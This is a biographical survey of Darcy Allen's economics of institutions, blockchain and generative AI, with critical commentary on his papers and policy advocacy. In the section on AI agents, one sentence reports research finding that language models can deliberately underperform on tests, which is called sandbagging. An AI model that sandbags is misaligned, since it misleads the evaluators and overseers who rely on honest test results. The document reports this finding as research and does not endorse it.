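# Darcy W. E. Allen: the career and work of an RMIT economist of blockchain and AI

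## Education, doctoral research and early policy work

Darcy W. E. Allen is an Australian economist and an associate professor at RMIT University in Melbourne. He studies how new technologies change the rules and organisations through which people deal with one another. He writes about artificial intelligence because software that can search for suppliers, negotiate terms and check deliveries may change the cost of these dealings, and therefore which kinds of contract, firm and law are worth having.

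Economists call any rule or organisational form that structures how people deal with one another an "institution", such as a contract, a firm, a market or a law. Boettke and Coyne (2009), in *Context Matters*, a survey of research on institutions and entrepreneurship, use the common shorthand "rules of the game" and include both formal and informal rules. A transaction cost is the cost of making an exchange happen, on top of the price. Someone buying a used car, for example, spends weekends looking for a seller, bargains, hires a mechanic to inspect the engine, and still runs the risk that the seller has hidden a fault. Institutions such as dealer warranties and consumer laws lower these costs.

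Allen draws on four economists who shaped this way of thinking. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has costs, so employing someone can cost less than negotiating a new deal with them every day. Oliver Williamson worked out which deals suit a market, a firm, or a hybrid of the two, such as a joint venture. Douglass North used institutions to explain why some countries grew rich and others did not. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist by training, studied communities that made their own rules for sharing a pasture or a fishery.

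Allen first applied their ideas at length to blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement, with no single party in charge. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically, for instance by releasing a payment once a delivery is confirmed.

Allen earned his bachelor's degree and PhD in economics at RMIT, according to his International Center for Law & Economics biography. He holds first class honours in economics and finance and was in the final stages of his doctorate in December 2016, according to the author notes in *On Regulation, Productivity and Growth* (Allen, Wild and Hogan 2016). According to his Policy Forum biography, examiners passed the thesis outright and it won a university-wide prize for research excellence.

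### How entrepreneurs pool what they know

Allen's academic research in these years dealt with the period before an industry forms around a new technology. For example, someone who owned one of the first cheap 3D printers might suspect that there was a business in it. She knew how the machine worked, but not what customers would want, what regulators would object to, or what would go wrong when she made a thousand parts instead of ten. Other people knew pieces of this, mostly from their own trial and error, but each piece was worth little until somebody combined it with the rest.

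In *How innovation commons contribute to discovering and developing new technologies*, Allen and Potts (2016) argued that the usual ways of gathering information fail an entrepreneur whose market does not exist yet. Prices are little help because they summarise what people know about goods they already trade. A firm can collect what its own staff know, but she cannot tell in advance whether the information she lacks is inside the firm. Public science needs direction, and nobody yet knows where to direct it. Contracts are risky too, because neither side can say what the information is worth before they have combined it.

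That leaves talking to other enthusiasts, which is also risky. A listener may take the idea and build the business himself, or attend meetings without contributing. The group therefore needs rules for screening members and punishing those who cheat or only take. Allen and Potts called a group that manages this an "innovation commons". Its members share information about a technology's uses, costs and problems, rather than ownership of the technology itself.

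Once a group's members have learned enough to estimate costs and customers, a firm can plan and invest, and pooling knowledge loses its advantage. Allen and Potts therefore expected most such groups to be temporary, either breaking up or turning into something like an industry association. They placed these groups in a "zero-th phase", before the three phases that followers of Joseph Schumpeter usually describe, in which an entrepreneur starts something, others adopt it and the economy settles around it. In their account, members can also use their pooled knowledge to find out whether an idea belongs in a start-up, a public laboratory or somewhere else.

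Allen and Potts took Ostrom as their model. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, and his readers took the remedy to be either private ownership or state control. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) documented communities that had managed shared resources with neither. Allen and Potts saw the same choice between private and state solutions in the economics of innovation. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 argued that competitive markets produce too little new knowledge because rivals can copy a discovery without paying for it. Governments responded with patents, which make the knowledge private, or with subsidies and public research. Allen and Potts thought the economics of innovation had not yet had its "Ostrom moment", and that economists had overlooked what a community could do for itself.

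Potts, an evolutionary economist at RMIT, took the idea furthest under its original name, the innovation commons. RMIT University's *Jason Potts* lists the theory among the fields he pioneered, and he published *Innovation Commons* in 2019. Allen's version drew more on Williamson. In an article on how entrepreneurs discover uses for blockchain, Allen (2019) described the problem as coordinating scattered "non-price information", and private self-governance within hybrids as one class of solution that keeps transaction costs down. He then wrote a 200-page book, *When Entrepreneurs Meet* (Allen, 2021), on who governs the earliest stage of entrepreneurship and with what rules. Its subjects include blockchain and hackerspaces, which are workshops that hobbyists run for themselves, sharing tools and teaching one another.

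Allen and Potts had no count of how often such groups succeed. They offered what they called "preliminary evidence" from cases, mainly hackerspaces and, more briefly, the origins of windsurfing, the early Australian wine industry and co-working spaces for blockchain developers. For hackerspaces they relied on other researchers' descriptions, including one study that found three of Ostrom's design rules at work in a single space. These groups all lasted long enough to be studied. Groups that broke up early would not be in the sample, and without them nobody can say whether good rules explain why others succeed.

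Borrowing from Ostrom raises a further difficulty. Her fishers and herders expected to deal with one another for decades, so anyone who cheated stood to lose the others' future cooperation. Members of an innovation commons expect the group to end just when the opportunity has become clear enough to be worth taking, which is also when the temptation to defect is strongest. Allen and Potts noted that opportunism was an ever-present problem, but their paper did not cover the specific mechanisms for overcoming it. Reputation, on which hackerspaces rely, may be part of the answer, because a person who steals from one group may be turned away by the next. It is unclear how much that restrains someone who has a valuable idea.

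The prediction about lifespan is also loose. Allen and Potts expect most innovation commons to collapse early, but they expect some to persist to stop a company from enclosing the technology, as open-source programmers try to do. They also suggest that the best lifespan may be decades when a technology has hidden dangers that emerge only after long use. Each claim is plausible, but together they fit almost any history. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a group dissolved because it had finished its work or because it had failed.

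Cuntz and Peuckert (2023), who studied hackerspaces and local start-ups, treated Allen and Potts's theory as a hypothesis with a serious rival. They called the approach "conceptual" and set it beside earlier research that credited hackerspaces' effect on business formation mostly to technical knowledge and shared production equipment. In that earlier explanation, founders benefit from a laser cutter and someone who can explain it, and the members' rules matter little. One could test the two explanations by comparing self-governed spaces with commercial or council-run workshops that offer the same machines.

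The best defence of Allen and Potts is that they claimed only that pooling can be comparatively cheap while uncertainty is high, not that all discoveries happen in a commons. Some historical support comes from the economic historian Robert C. Allen, a different scholar, whom they cited. His 1983 work on "collective invention" described English ironmasters openly sharing the results of their blast furnace designs. Those ironmasters, however, were established firms improving a known process, not amateurs looking for a use for a new one. The theory still does not specify in advance which opportunities call for which arrangement. Monteiro and Miranda (2025), in *Governing entrepreneurial opportunities*, attempted something similar for established organisations, using Williamson's method to sort licences, joint ventures, hackathons and accelerators by attributes such as how far each one shifts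 decision rights.

### The Institute of Public Affairs

While a doctoral student, Allen also worked as a research fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs (IPA), a free-market think tank in Melbourne, and edited its magazine, the *IPA Review*. The IPA is on the right of Australian politics on economic questions and campaigns for limited government, free movement of capital and less regulation, aims that Allen shared. In the 2016 paper that he sent to the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, Allen, Wild and Hogan recommended "a classically liberal approach to economic policy". Their proposals included lifting moratoria on energy exploration, ending restrictions on foreign ships in coastal trade, loosening workplace law and repealing the provisions that environmental groups used to challenge projects in court.

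Much of his work there concerned "red tape". Allen observed in *Five principles of red tape reduction* that one person's red tape may be another's indispensable safeguard. He and his colleagues defined red tape as any regulation above the minimum level at which costs equal benefits. They said it cost Australia at least $176 billion a year in lost output, about 11 per cent of GDP, a figure the IPA had derived from regressions comparing countries over time. APO's *Darcy Allen* page lists the *Five principles* report, along with a paper on decentralising the protection of threatened species.

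The IPA's $176 billion estimate was used for years and deserves some suspicion. A report from the Parliament of Australia set it beside an estimate that complying with some 85,000 federal regulations costs $65 billion a year. The two measure different things, since the IPA also wanted to count the businesses that never opened and the jobs that were never created. That is a legitimate aim, but a comparison of national output cannot show which Australian rules cost more than they are worth, as the definition of red tape requires. It also misses benefits that do not appear in GDP, such as the survival of a species. The meaning of the figure also changed. It was a lower bound in the 2016 submission, but the publisher's description of *Australia's Red Tape Crisis* (Allen and Berg, 2018), a collection the two men edited, puts the cost of red tape at "as much as" $176 billion.

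His other subject was the sharing economy, then the common name for platforms such as Uber and Airbnb. In December 2014 Allen and Chris Berg, a senior fellow at the IPA, warned in the subtitle of a paper that over-regulation could "destroy an economic revolution". When SBS News interviewed him about the paper for *Over-regulation posing threat to Uber, Airbnb*, Allen called top-down control "a fairly archaic sort of way to regulate". He argued that smartphones had made a better way possible, because customers could now rate the people they dealt with.

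The IPA used the paper in 2016, when a Victorian parliamentary committee was considering how to treat ride-sharing. Aaron Lane, the IPA's legal fellow, built on Allen and Berg's research in a submission titled *Inquiry into Ride Sourcing Services* (Lane 2016). He asked the committee to adopt "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies and business models by default. He argued that regulators should let self-regulation develop first and step in only on evidence that it had failed, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted the rule. He also argued that cars had stood idle and people had lacked work largely because of the high transaction costs of matching drivers with passengers, which the platforms had lowered. He wanted drivers kept outside employment law and opposed compensation for taxi owners.

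Part of this was close to a consensus view. The Grattan Institute, another Melbourne think tank, estimated that the sharing economy could save Australians more than $500 million on taxi bills. In its report on the subject, *Peer-to-peer pressure*, Minifie (2016) told governments not to slow the platforms down to protect vested interests. The case for self-regulation was weaker. Lane supported it by listing Uber's procedures as of December 2014, including driver background checks, vehicle standards, insurance and ratings, but such a list is a poor substitute for accident and complaint rates. Ratings also come only from people who got a ride, so they cannot be used to count the passengers in wheelchairs who never found one.

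Lane's description of these arrangements as "bottom-up" is also a stretch. In the fisheries Ostrom studied, the people who had to obey the rules wrote them. Uber's drivers and passengers rate one another, but the company decides what happens to a driver whose rating drops. The evidence that communities can look after a shared resource does not apply to this kind of government by a firm. The hackerspaces in Allen's academic work are much closer to what Ostrom described.

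The scholarship and the advocacy nonetheless clearly overlap. The phrase "permissionless innovation" appears in both the IPA's ride-sharing submission and the innovation commons paper, which were published in the same year. In the paper, Allen and Potts used it for a space in which small experiments reveal a technology's unintended consequences before anyone launches it widely. They allowed that the technology might then do best in a firm, in a market or in government hands, whereas in his policy work Allen started from a strong presumption against the state.

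He kept these ties after he returned to RMIT as a postdoctoral researcher at its Blockchain Innovation Hub. In July 2019 he was still an adjunct fellow of the IPA and an academic fellow of the Australian Taxpayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes (Devpolicy, *Darcy Allen*, 2019). Sinclair Davidson, an RMIT professor who became a regular co-author, has held the same two affiliations (RMIT University, *Sinclair Davidson*). Berg and Lane, who also became co-authors, were colleagues from the IPA.

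Before he finished his doctorate, Allen already held several positions that he later applied to blockchain and AI. He believed that new technologies matter because they lower transaction costs, that people should be free to experiment until someone shows harm, and that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. He also continued to write about red tape. In a later article for *The Spectator Australia*, he and Berg urged Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to copy the Canadian province of British Columbia, which they said had halved its red tape over 15 years by counting restrictive clauses in its regulations and making ministers answerable for the total.

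## Blockchain research with Potts, Davidson and Berg

Allen's doctoral thesis is dated 31 August 2017. Six days later, RMIT announced its Blockchain Innovation Hub in *World’s first research centre on social science of blockchain* (Glanz, 2017). The Hub, led by Jason Potts in the College of Business, would study the social and economic effects of blockchains, measure the blockchain economy, advise companies and governments, and prepare students for jobs in the industry.

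Allen was a postdoctoral fellow there in 2019, then a research fellow and senior research fellow, and served as deputy director from 2022 to 2024, according to his RMIT profile. In 2020 RMIT put $6 million into the Hub, whose researchers had contributed to the Australian government's National Blockchain Roadmap. CoinDesk reported that the Hub's partners included IBM, Amazon Web Services, Deloitte and EY, and that its researchers helped gather data from a pilot of Water Ledger, a blockchain platform for trading water. In March 2026 RMIT's *Our Research* page still listed the Hub among the research groups of the School of Economics, Finance and Marketing.

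Allen rarely wrote alone in these years. Potts, who won the Schumpeter Prize in 2000, brought evolutionary economics, the study of why some technologies and rules spread through an economy while others die out. Sinclair Davidson brought institutional economics and finance, and Chris Berg brought an interest in regulation and political ideas. Aaron Lane worked on the legal questions. In 2023, when Australian banks were restricting payments to cryptocurrency exchanges because of scams, Lane said in RMIT's *Banking bans are not the answer to crypto scams* that banks should weigh the risks rather than cut customers off.

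### Ledgers without a keeper

Davidson, de Filippi and Potts (2018) gave the fullest statement of the group's shared thesis in *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism*, a paper that Allen did not write. It starts from the ledger, a record of who owns what and who has agreed to what. Strangers can trade cheaply if they believe the same ledger, so societies have left the important ledgers to large central bodies, such as governments for land titles and banks for deposits. These bodies are expensive to run, and they can overcharge or abuse their position.

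Bitcoin, released in 2009, records payments in a ledger that no central party keeps. Earlier attempts at digital cash had struggled to stop people from spending the same coin twice unless a trusted company checked every payment. On Bitcoin, computers compete to add the next batch of payments by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but little to check. The winner earns new coins. Each batch refers to the one before it, so anyone altering an old payment would have to redo all the later work faster than everyone else. Ethereum, a later blockchain, stores programs as well as payments, which makes smart contracts possible.

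Davidson and his co-authors called blockchain an "institutional technology". Until 2009, they argued, people coordinated through firms, markets, commons, clubs, long-term business relationships and governments, and blockchain added another way to do so. It had property rights, because only the holder of a private key can move an entry, and it had its own money, law in the form of code, and finance in the form of token sales. People could weigh it against a firm or a market as a place to do business, much as Coase and Williamson had weighed firms against markets. Davidson and his co-authors thought this was the main point, and that other economists had missed it. Some of those economists treated blockchain as a general purpose technology, like electricity, that would raise output in many industries, while others, including Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans, treated it as a way to make markets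 cheaper to use.

Davidson and colleagues did not claim to know whether blockchains would raise productivity, and they described adoption as "growing, but still very low". This makes their thesis hard to refute, because blockchains could be a new kind of institution even if few people need them. The stronger claim, that blockchains compete with firms and governments, depends on whether people choose them when they have an alternative.

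It is also debatable how separate the new institution is from the old ones. *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* describes networks that compete much as firms do and whose members must keep changing the rules when something unexpected happens. The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts that Davidson and colleagues gave as an example, had already shown this difficulty. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to withdraw about a third of its money. Although the code had run as written, Ethereum's developers and most of its users agreed to change the record and return the money, while a minority carried on with the old version as Ethereum Classic.

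Davidson and colleagues counted this ability to "fork", or split off with a copy of the software, as a protection because people who lose an argument can leave. The protection is limited because a person who leaves alone has a copy of the ledger but nobody to trade with.

### A container of beef

Supply chains are a good test of the thesis because many firms have to rely on one another's records. In 2019, Allen, Berg, Davidson, Potts and Mikayla Novak wrote an article on international policy for blockchain supply chains.

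Suppose an abattoir in Victoria sends a container of chilled beef to a buyer in Osaka. The abattoir, trucking company, port, shipping line, customs office and bank each keep their own records, and clerks spend hours making them match. A shared ledger gives them one record to check. A veterinary inspector can sign the health certificate once, and the buyer can confirm that nobody has changed it. A smart contract can hold the buyer's money and release it when the port reports arrival and the container's sensor shows that the meat stayed cold. This also protects the abattoir from a buyer who waits until the beef is on the dock and then demands a discount.

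Other costs remain. The abattoir still has to find a buyer and agree on a price, and the two can still disagree about whether the meat is as good as promised. The contract also relies entirely on the sensor's readings. If somebody puts the sensor in the coldest corner of the container, or swaps the beef after the inspection, the blockchain will preserve a false record. Negotiation may even cost more than before, because the parties have to decide in advance what happens if a typhoon delays the ship or the sensor fails for an hour, and write it into the code.

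An ordinary database would also provide most of the savings if the firms could agree on who should run it, so a blockchain has a particular advantage only when they cannot. Maersk, the shipping company, and IBM built such a system, TradeLens, for container shipping. In November 2022 they announced that they would close it because they had not won the cooperation of the whole industry. Sharing the ledger had not settled who was in charge of the project, and rival shipping lines had been wary of a platform that a competitor had helped to build.

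### Disputes that code cannot settle

Allen, Lane and Poblet (2020) took up the problem of disagreements in *The Governance of Blockchain Dispute Resolution*, published in the *Harvard Negotiation Law Review*. They started from the premise that no contract covers everything that might happen. A smart contract makes this worse in one respect, because it carries out the terms before anyone can object, and the result is hard to reverse.

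They compared ways of settling a dispute by two costs, using a framework that Simeon Djankov and four other economists published in 2003. "Disorder costs" are losses that private people impose, for example when the other side cheats. "Dictatorship costs" are losses from the use of state power. Private negotiation has high disorder costs and low dictatorship costs. Moving from negotiation to arbitration, then courts, then regulators lowers disorder costs but raises dictatorship costs. A new method is worth having if it lowers the total of the two costs.

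Allen, Lane and Poblet then examined eight start-ups, mainly through the companies' own websites and concept papers. Kleros, for example, assigns each case at random to a paid crowd of jurors who vote on the evidence, and a smart contract then sends the money to the winner. Blockchain Arbitration Forum provides code that lets a party pause a contract and call in a human arbitrator. The researchers found two broad approaches: separate arbitration services, and procedures written into the contract itself. They had too little data to say whether any of the eight worked, and described the available reports as largely promotional.

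They concluded that most disputes would still need people, a view more cautious than much of the industry's marketing. They also rejected the word "trustless", which Davidson and colleagues had used for blockchains two years earlier, and preferred to call blockchains machines for producing trust. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsch took a similar position in *Blockchain and the Inevitability of Disputes* (2019), arguing that blockchain designers had to accept conflict as inevitable and trust as something human.

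In a New York University law journal, Minn objected to leaving disputes to the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through smart contracts and votes. When a majority decides a case in which it has an interest, the minority has little reason to expect fairness, so Minn wanted neutral outsiders to judge such disputes and enforce the duties of those in control. Allen, Lane and Poblet had already allowed for outside judges, suggesting that a court or arbitrator could publish its ruling in a form that a smart contract can read and carry out. They did not recommend any one method because they thought only the parties could judge the costs. This is reasonable, but it weakens their framework. If the costs exist only in the parties' minds, whatever they choose will look like the least costly option, and an observer cannot show that they chose badly.

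### Votes as property

In *Cryptodemocracy*, Allen, Berg and Lane (2019) applied the same reasoning to voting. They proposed treating a vote as a bundle of property rights that its owner could split by issue, delegate under a contract, or sell. A nurse might delegate her union vote on pay to a colleague who understands hospital budgets and keep her vote on rosters. A smart contract could cancel the delegation if the colleague backed a pay rise below an agreed figure.

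Abigail Devereaux, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, explained its framework in terms of decision costs and agency costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching a collective choice, and agency costs are what voters lose when a representative does something other than what they wanted. Athenian democracy had high decision costs and low agency costs because citizens decided matters themselves. Electing a president is the reverse. Allen, Berg and Lane argued that divisible, contractable votes would allow arrangements between these two, with lower costs of both kinds. They described a cryptodemocracy as infrastructure on which people could build many systems of government, and applied the idea to companies and labour unions. They also imagined delegates who would offer services in exchange for votes and gather followers across borders, a little like new states that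 people join voluntarily.

Selling votes is the most controversial part of the book. The argument for it is that people who care strongly about an issue could buy votes from people who care little, leaving both groups better off. But everyone else has to live with the result. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to refuse a small payment, and a rich buyer might collect a majority for far less than control is worth.

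Victoria adopted the secret ballot in 1856. One benefit of secrecy is that someone who bribes a voter cannot check how that person voted. A smart contract that paid out when the vote was cast would let the buyer check. Allen and his co-authors usually treat high transaction costs as a problem, but here the high cost of buying votes protects the public.

Devereaux replied that it was unclear whether a market in votes would favour the rich more than lobbying already does, and that members could agree at the outset on rules to prevent it. This is persuasive for a club or a union that people can leave, but less so for a country. A ban on sales would also remove much of what is new in the proposal. In *Voting Over a Distributed Ledger*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues credited online voting with faster counts, easier access and less burden on voters. None of these benefits requires a market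 in votes. The book's case is strongest for companies, where shareholders already buy and sell votes along with their shares.

### Giving tokens away

Many blockchain projects have since created something close to a market in votes. They issue tokens that carry the right to vote on the project's rules, and holders can sell them at any time. Projects often begin with an "airdrop", giving their users a large batch of tokens that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

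In *Why airdrop cryptocurrency tokens?*, published in the *Journal of Business Research*, Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) studied 12 prominent airdrops between 2014 and 2022. They found that projects gave tokens away for two main reasons. One was marketing, and the other was to spread ownership and control, which could build a community, make the network more secure and offer some protection from regulators. They disclosed that they had received some of the airdrops. Their cases show why projects give tokens away, but 12 high-profile examples cannot show how often airdrops succeed. The regulatory motive is also a reason for caution, because founders can benefit from looking decentralised even if they have kept control.

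Later evidence supports the marketing motive better than the hope of spreading control. In *Spillover Effects of Airdrops*, Guo, Wang and Li (2023) used an airdrop at Axie Infinity, an online game, as a natural experiment. Engagement rose among both recipients and non-recipients, partly because they expected another airdrop. But recipients tended to sell at once, often more tokens than they had been given. Blockworks' *Are crypto airdrops falling out of fashion?* described people who used automated accounts to collect free tokens from projects that did not interest them. The company LayerZero responded by asking each claimant to donate ten cents per token.

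Selling tokens affects control because most of these projects give one vote to each token, not to each person. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023) warned in *Airdrops* that this rule can give power to large holders. An equal giveaway does not prevent this, since small holders can sell to large ones afterwards. Allen, Berg and Lane had reported decentralisation as an aim of the projects, not a result, so the later studies do not contradict their paper. Those studies are a bigger problem for *Cryptodemocracy*, which relied on vote trading to move power to the people who cared most about an issue, because trading in a token vote may instead move power to the people with the most money.

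### How institutions spread

Allen and four co-authors, including Berg, turned the thesis into a model of evolution in *Blockchain and the evolution of institutional technologies* (*Research Policy*, 2020). Economists who study innovation usually hold institutions fixed and let technologies compete. Allen and his co-authors argued that blockchains make it easy to invent institutions, so institutions compete too. They used a replicator model, a tool from biology in which a type spreads if it does better than average. Its standard form is dx/dt = x(f − F), where x is the share of dealings that use an institution, f is how well it performs and F is the average performance of all the institutions in use.

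According to the equation, a blockchain that handles 1 per cent of an industry's dealings and has a steady advantage of 0.1 a year over its only rival would need about 46 years to handle half. Slow adoption is therefore compatible with the theory. But the advantage is unlikely to be steady, because a shared ledger is worth little until others join. A blockchain that performs worse than its rival while it is small will shrink, however well it might have performed at full size.

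The main conclusion of this theoretical paper was that if blockchains help people experiment with institutions, then tax and legal rules that affect blockchains are a form of innovation policy, and governments should leave room for the experiments. Berg, Davidson and Potts (2019) went further in *Capitalism after Satoshi*. They argued that governments had justified much twentieth-century regulation as a check on large hierarchical companies, so the case for regulation would weaken if blockchains flattened those companies.

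Two short books from 2020 carried these ideas to a wider audience. In *The New Technologies of Freedom*, Allen, Berg and Davidson argued that people could gain liberty by building and using tools such as blockchains, without waiting for politicians to grant it. In *Unfreeze*, written with Lane and Potts, they argued that an economy could not simply restart after the pandemic lockdowns, because many of the relationships between firms, workers and customers had broken, and that governments should remove regulations so that entrepreneurs could form new ones. Australia's job market recovered without such a program. Unemployment fell to about 3.5 per cent in mid-2022, the lowest in almost 50 years, though productivity growth remained poor.

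### Adoption by 2026

The thesis has been tested in practice for nearly a decade, and one of the most expensive tests took place in Australia. In 2017, the Australian Securities Exchange decided to replace its system for recording and settling share trades with a blockchain-based one. It stopped the project in November 2022 and wrote off about $250 million.

Shilovsky (2026), in *'Lack of support' as Australia lags behind on blockchain*, reported that tokenisation, or issuing blockchain tokens that represent assets such as shares or property, was starting to attract Australian investors. He blamed Australia's lag on slow regulation and limited government support. That explanation fits Allen's view of regulation, but it does not account for TradeLens, which failed to win over its own industry, or for the exchange, which struggled to make its design work.

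Finance has moved faster. The total value of stablecoins, tokens that companies promise to redeem for ordinary money, passed $300 billion in October 2025. Olivier expects blockchain to bring the biggest change in market infrastructure since electronic trading replaced paper (*In its second act, blockchain will transform traditional finance*, 2026). He leads an accounting firm's digital assets practice, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

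Much of this growth still relies on trusted middlemen. A stablecoin is only as reliable as the company that holds its reserves. When Standard Chartered tested a brokerage service for bitcoin and ether in July 2026, it stood between the two sides of each trade and guaranteed the credit (Bacudo, 2026, *Standard Chartered tests digital asset prime brokerage*). Two months later, the Australian lender Block Earner began offering loans for house deposits, secured by the borrower's bitcoin. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Block Earner & Century 21 launch Bitcoin home loans* that the mortgage itself still comes from a conventional lender, which has no direct exposure to the bitcoin.

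## First writing on generative AI, 2023 and 2024

Allen and his colleagues had already asked which costs of dealing with other people blockchain lowers. In their view, it lowered the cost of keeping a record that strangers could believe. Within a year of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, they were asking the same question about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Potts, Allen, Berg and their RMIT colleague Nataliya Ilyushina answered it for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, in a 2023 working paper, *Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs*.

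### What it costs to rely on someone else

Economists call a person who wants a job done the principal, and whoever does it for her the agent. The two rarely want exactly the same thing, and the agent usually knows more about how the work is going. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting loss, called the agency cost, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on supervision, such as audits. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, such as on insurance. The residual loss is the remaining gap between what the principal wanted and what she got. Johannes and Lefebvre found in *Higher agency costs in smaller firms?* that these costs are higher in smaller private companies, partly because their shareholders are less able to monitor them.

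A principal who uses a language model does not have to guard against a worker padding their hours or steering the project towards their own promotion, but she does have to check for errors. For example, a wine exporter in Adelaide who wants a report on which of two Asian markets to enter can hire an analyst or use a language model. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Hired analyst | Language model |
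|---|---|---|
| Price of the work | $4,000 | $50 |
| Monitoring | $600 | $800 |
| Bonding | $200 | $0 |
| Residual loss | $700 | $300 |
| **Agency cost** | **$1,500** | **$1,100** |
| **Total** | **$5,500** | **$1,150** |

Monitoring takes the exporter's own time. She skims the analyst's drafts, but she checks every number in the model's report against its source. The analyst carries professional insurance and adds the premium to the bill, while the model comes with no guarantee. The analyst is also cautious and recommends the more familiar market, which costs the exporter $700 in lost sales. With the model, there is a 5 per cent chance that she misses a false number and makes a $6,000 mistake as a result, an average loss of $300.

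The model saves her $4,350, of which $3,950 comes from cheaper work, as with any labour-saving machine, and only $400 from lower agency cost. If false numbers get past her 15 per cent of the time, the residual loss rises to $900 and the agency cost to $1,700, which is more than the analyst's. She would still use the model because it is cheap. The spread of AI through business is therefore not enough to confirm the paper's thesis, which depends on how much checking costs and how many errors it misses. Small firms have the most to gain from an agent that needs no supervision, but they may also be the worst at checking one.

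Allen's co-authors wrote two related papers. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) asked whether AI could make central planning work, and concluded that AI can process information but cannot supply the local knowledge people discover by acting in markets. In *Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots*, Berg, Davidson and Potts (2023) argued that generative models need blockchain to constrain them because they are unpredictable.

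Employees also use language models, and this can raise agency costs inside a firm, because a manager who is unaware that a chatbot drafted a memo does not know which mistakes to look for. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on legal, audit and advisory work in consulting firms, where some staff conceal their use of ChatGPT.

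AI may also make excellent work more expensive to motivate. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, modelled workers whose effort an employer cannot write into a contract. In their model, AI makes all work easier, but it helps more with passable work than with excellent work. Suppose that, before AI, an employee needed $100 to make up for the effort of excellent work and $60 for passable work. Her employer had to make excellence worth at least $40 more to her. If AI cuts the two figures to $80 and $20, the gap grows to $60. The firm has less effort to compensate but must offer a larger reward for excellence, so some firms will stop paying for it and offer worse jobs at lower wages, even where the good jobs created more value in total. This result is theoretical and depends on AI helping most with mediocre work.

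### When the agent is software

The main objection to the 2023 paper is that an AI system is itself an agent and may not do what the principal asked. *Of Models and Tin Men* examined principal-agent problems in language models in the same year. The objection has become more pressing with AI agents, which plan and act for someone over many steps.

The economist Lynne Kiesling described on her blog, Knowledge Problem, a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heat pump overnight. The family wakes up to a warm house and a lower bill, with little idea of what the agent did or why. In *Markets, agency, and trust* (2026), Kiesling and her co-authors, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin, argued that AI moves the problem of scattered knowledge into the relationship between principal and agent. In their account, searching and bargaining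 become much easier, and people are held back instead by the difficulty of specifying what they want, monitoring the result and settling who is liable.

Specifying what you want is hard because people often find out only when they see the result. A family may say it wants the lowest bill and then discover, on the morning of an unplanned trip, that it also wanted a full battery. Even a perfectly obedient agent would have got this wrong, so better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. Constant supervision would catch it, but then there would be little point in delegating. McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin therefore want designers to treat trust as a testable requirement, with records of what an agent did and ways for its owner to overrule it.

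AI systems can also fall short when the instructions are clear. Researchers have found that models can deliberately underperform on a test, a behavior the researchers call "sandbagging".

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analysed such failures using the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency. A human analyst who cheats a client can lose money, a licence or a reputation, but a model has none of these to lose, so any guarantee has to come from the company that sells it. The exporter who dismissed her analyst now depends on that software developer, which has interests of its own.

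Berg, Davidson and Potts, from Allen's group, accepted that models are unpredictable and looked to blockchain to constrain them. A smart contract can limit how much an AI agent spends, but it cannot verify that a market report is accurate. Allen, Berg and Lane relied on users to check what a model produces. This works well where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as with a program that can be tested. The 2023 thesis is convincing in those cases but weaker for advice, because a client may learn that the advice was bad only after acting on it, if at all.

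### The New South Wales inquiry

In December 2023 Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) made a submission, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. They called generative AI a general purpose technology, the label that Davidson and colleagues had thought failed to capture what mattered about blockchain. Citing the agency cost paper, they added that AI might also lower transaction costs and reorganise economic activity. Most of the submission dealt with common worries about hallucinations, bias, work and competition.

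Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a model produces. Allen, Berg and Lane attributed them partly to the randomness that makes generative AI creative, and said its main purpose was creativity, not accuracy. They wanted users to become more sceptical and to check answers with web searches and their own expertise. This is sensible advice for a copywriter, but a tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give wants an accurate answer, and is asking because she lacks the expertise to check it. Randomness is also only part of the cause, since a model set to give the same answer every time can still be wrong.

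On bias, they objected to measuring AI against a perfectly unbiased system. Models pick up prejudices from the human writing they learn from, and the human feedback used to correct them can add new ones. They argued that the useful question was "biased compared to what?" A bank considering AI to assess loans should compare it with its current loan officers, who have prejudices too. This is the most persuasive part of the submission, but a prejudiced loan officer affects one branch, whereas a model that many banks use can turn away the same people everywhere. Applicants are also badly placed to notice bias, because it usually shows up only across many decisions and each applicant sees one.

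Allen, Berg and Lane saw competition at three levels: between the underlying models, between interfaces such as ChatGPT and Bing, and between the applications that other firms build on top. They expected a mix of closed corporate models and open-source ones, and both have since developed. They opposed licences for AI models, which OpenAI's chief executive had proposed to the US Congress that May. Companies with many lawyers can get a licence more easily, so licensing could shut out small developers and open-source projects, and regulators could lock in rules for a technology they did not yet understand. OpenAI's proposal fit Allen's long-held view that established firms welcome regulation that keeps out competitors.

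They also rejected the precautionary principle, which they argued gives too much weight to the visible harms of a new technology and too little to its future benefits. They cited Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, whose title the IPA had already used as a slogan in its work on ride-sharing. The argument suits harms that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot giving a shop's customers the wrong opening hours.

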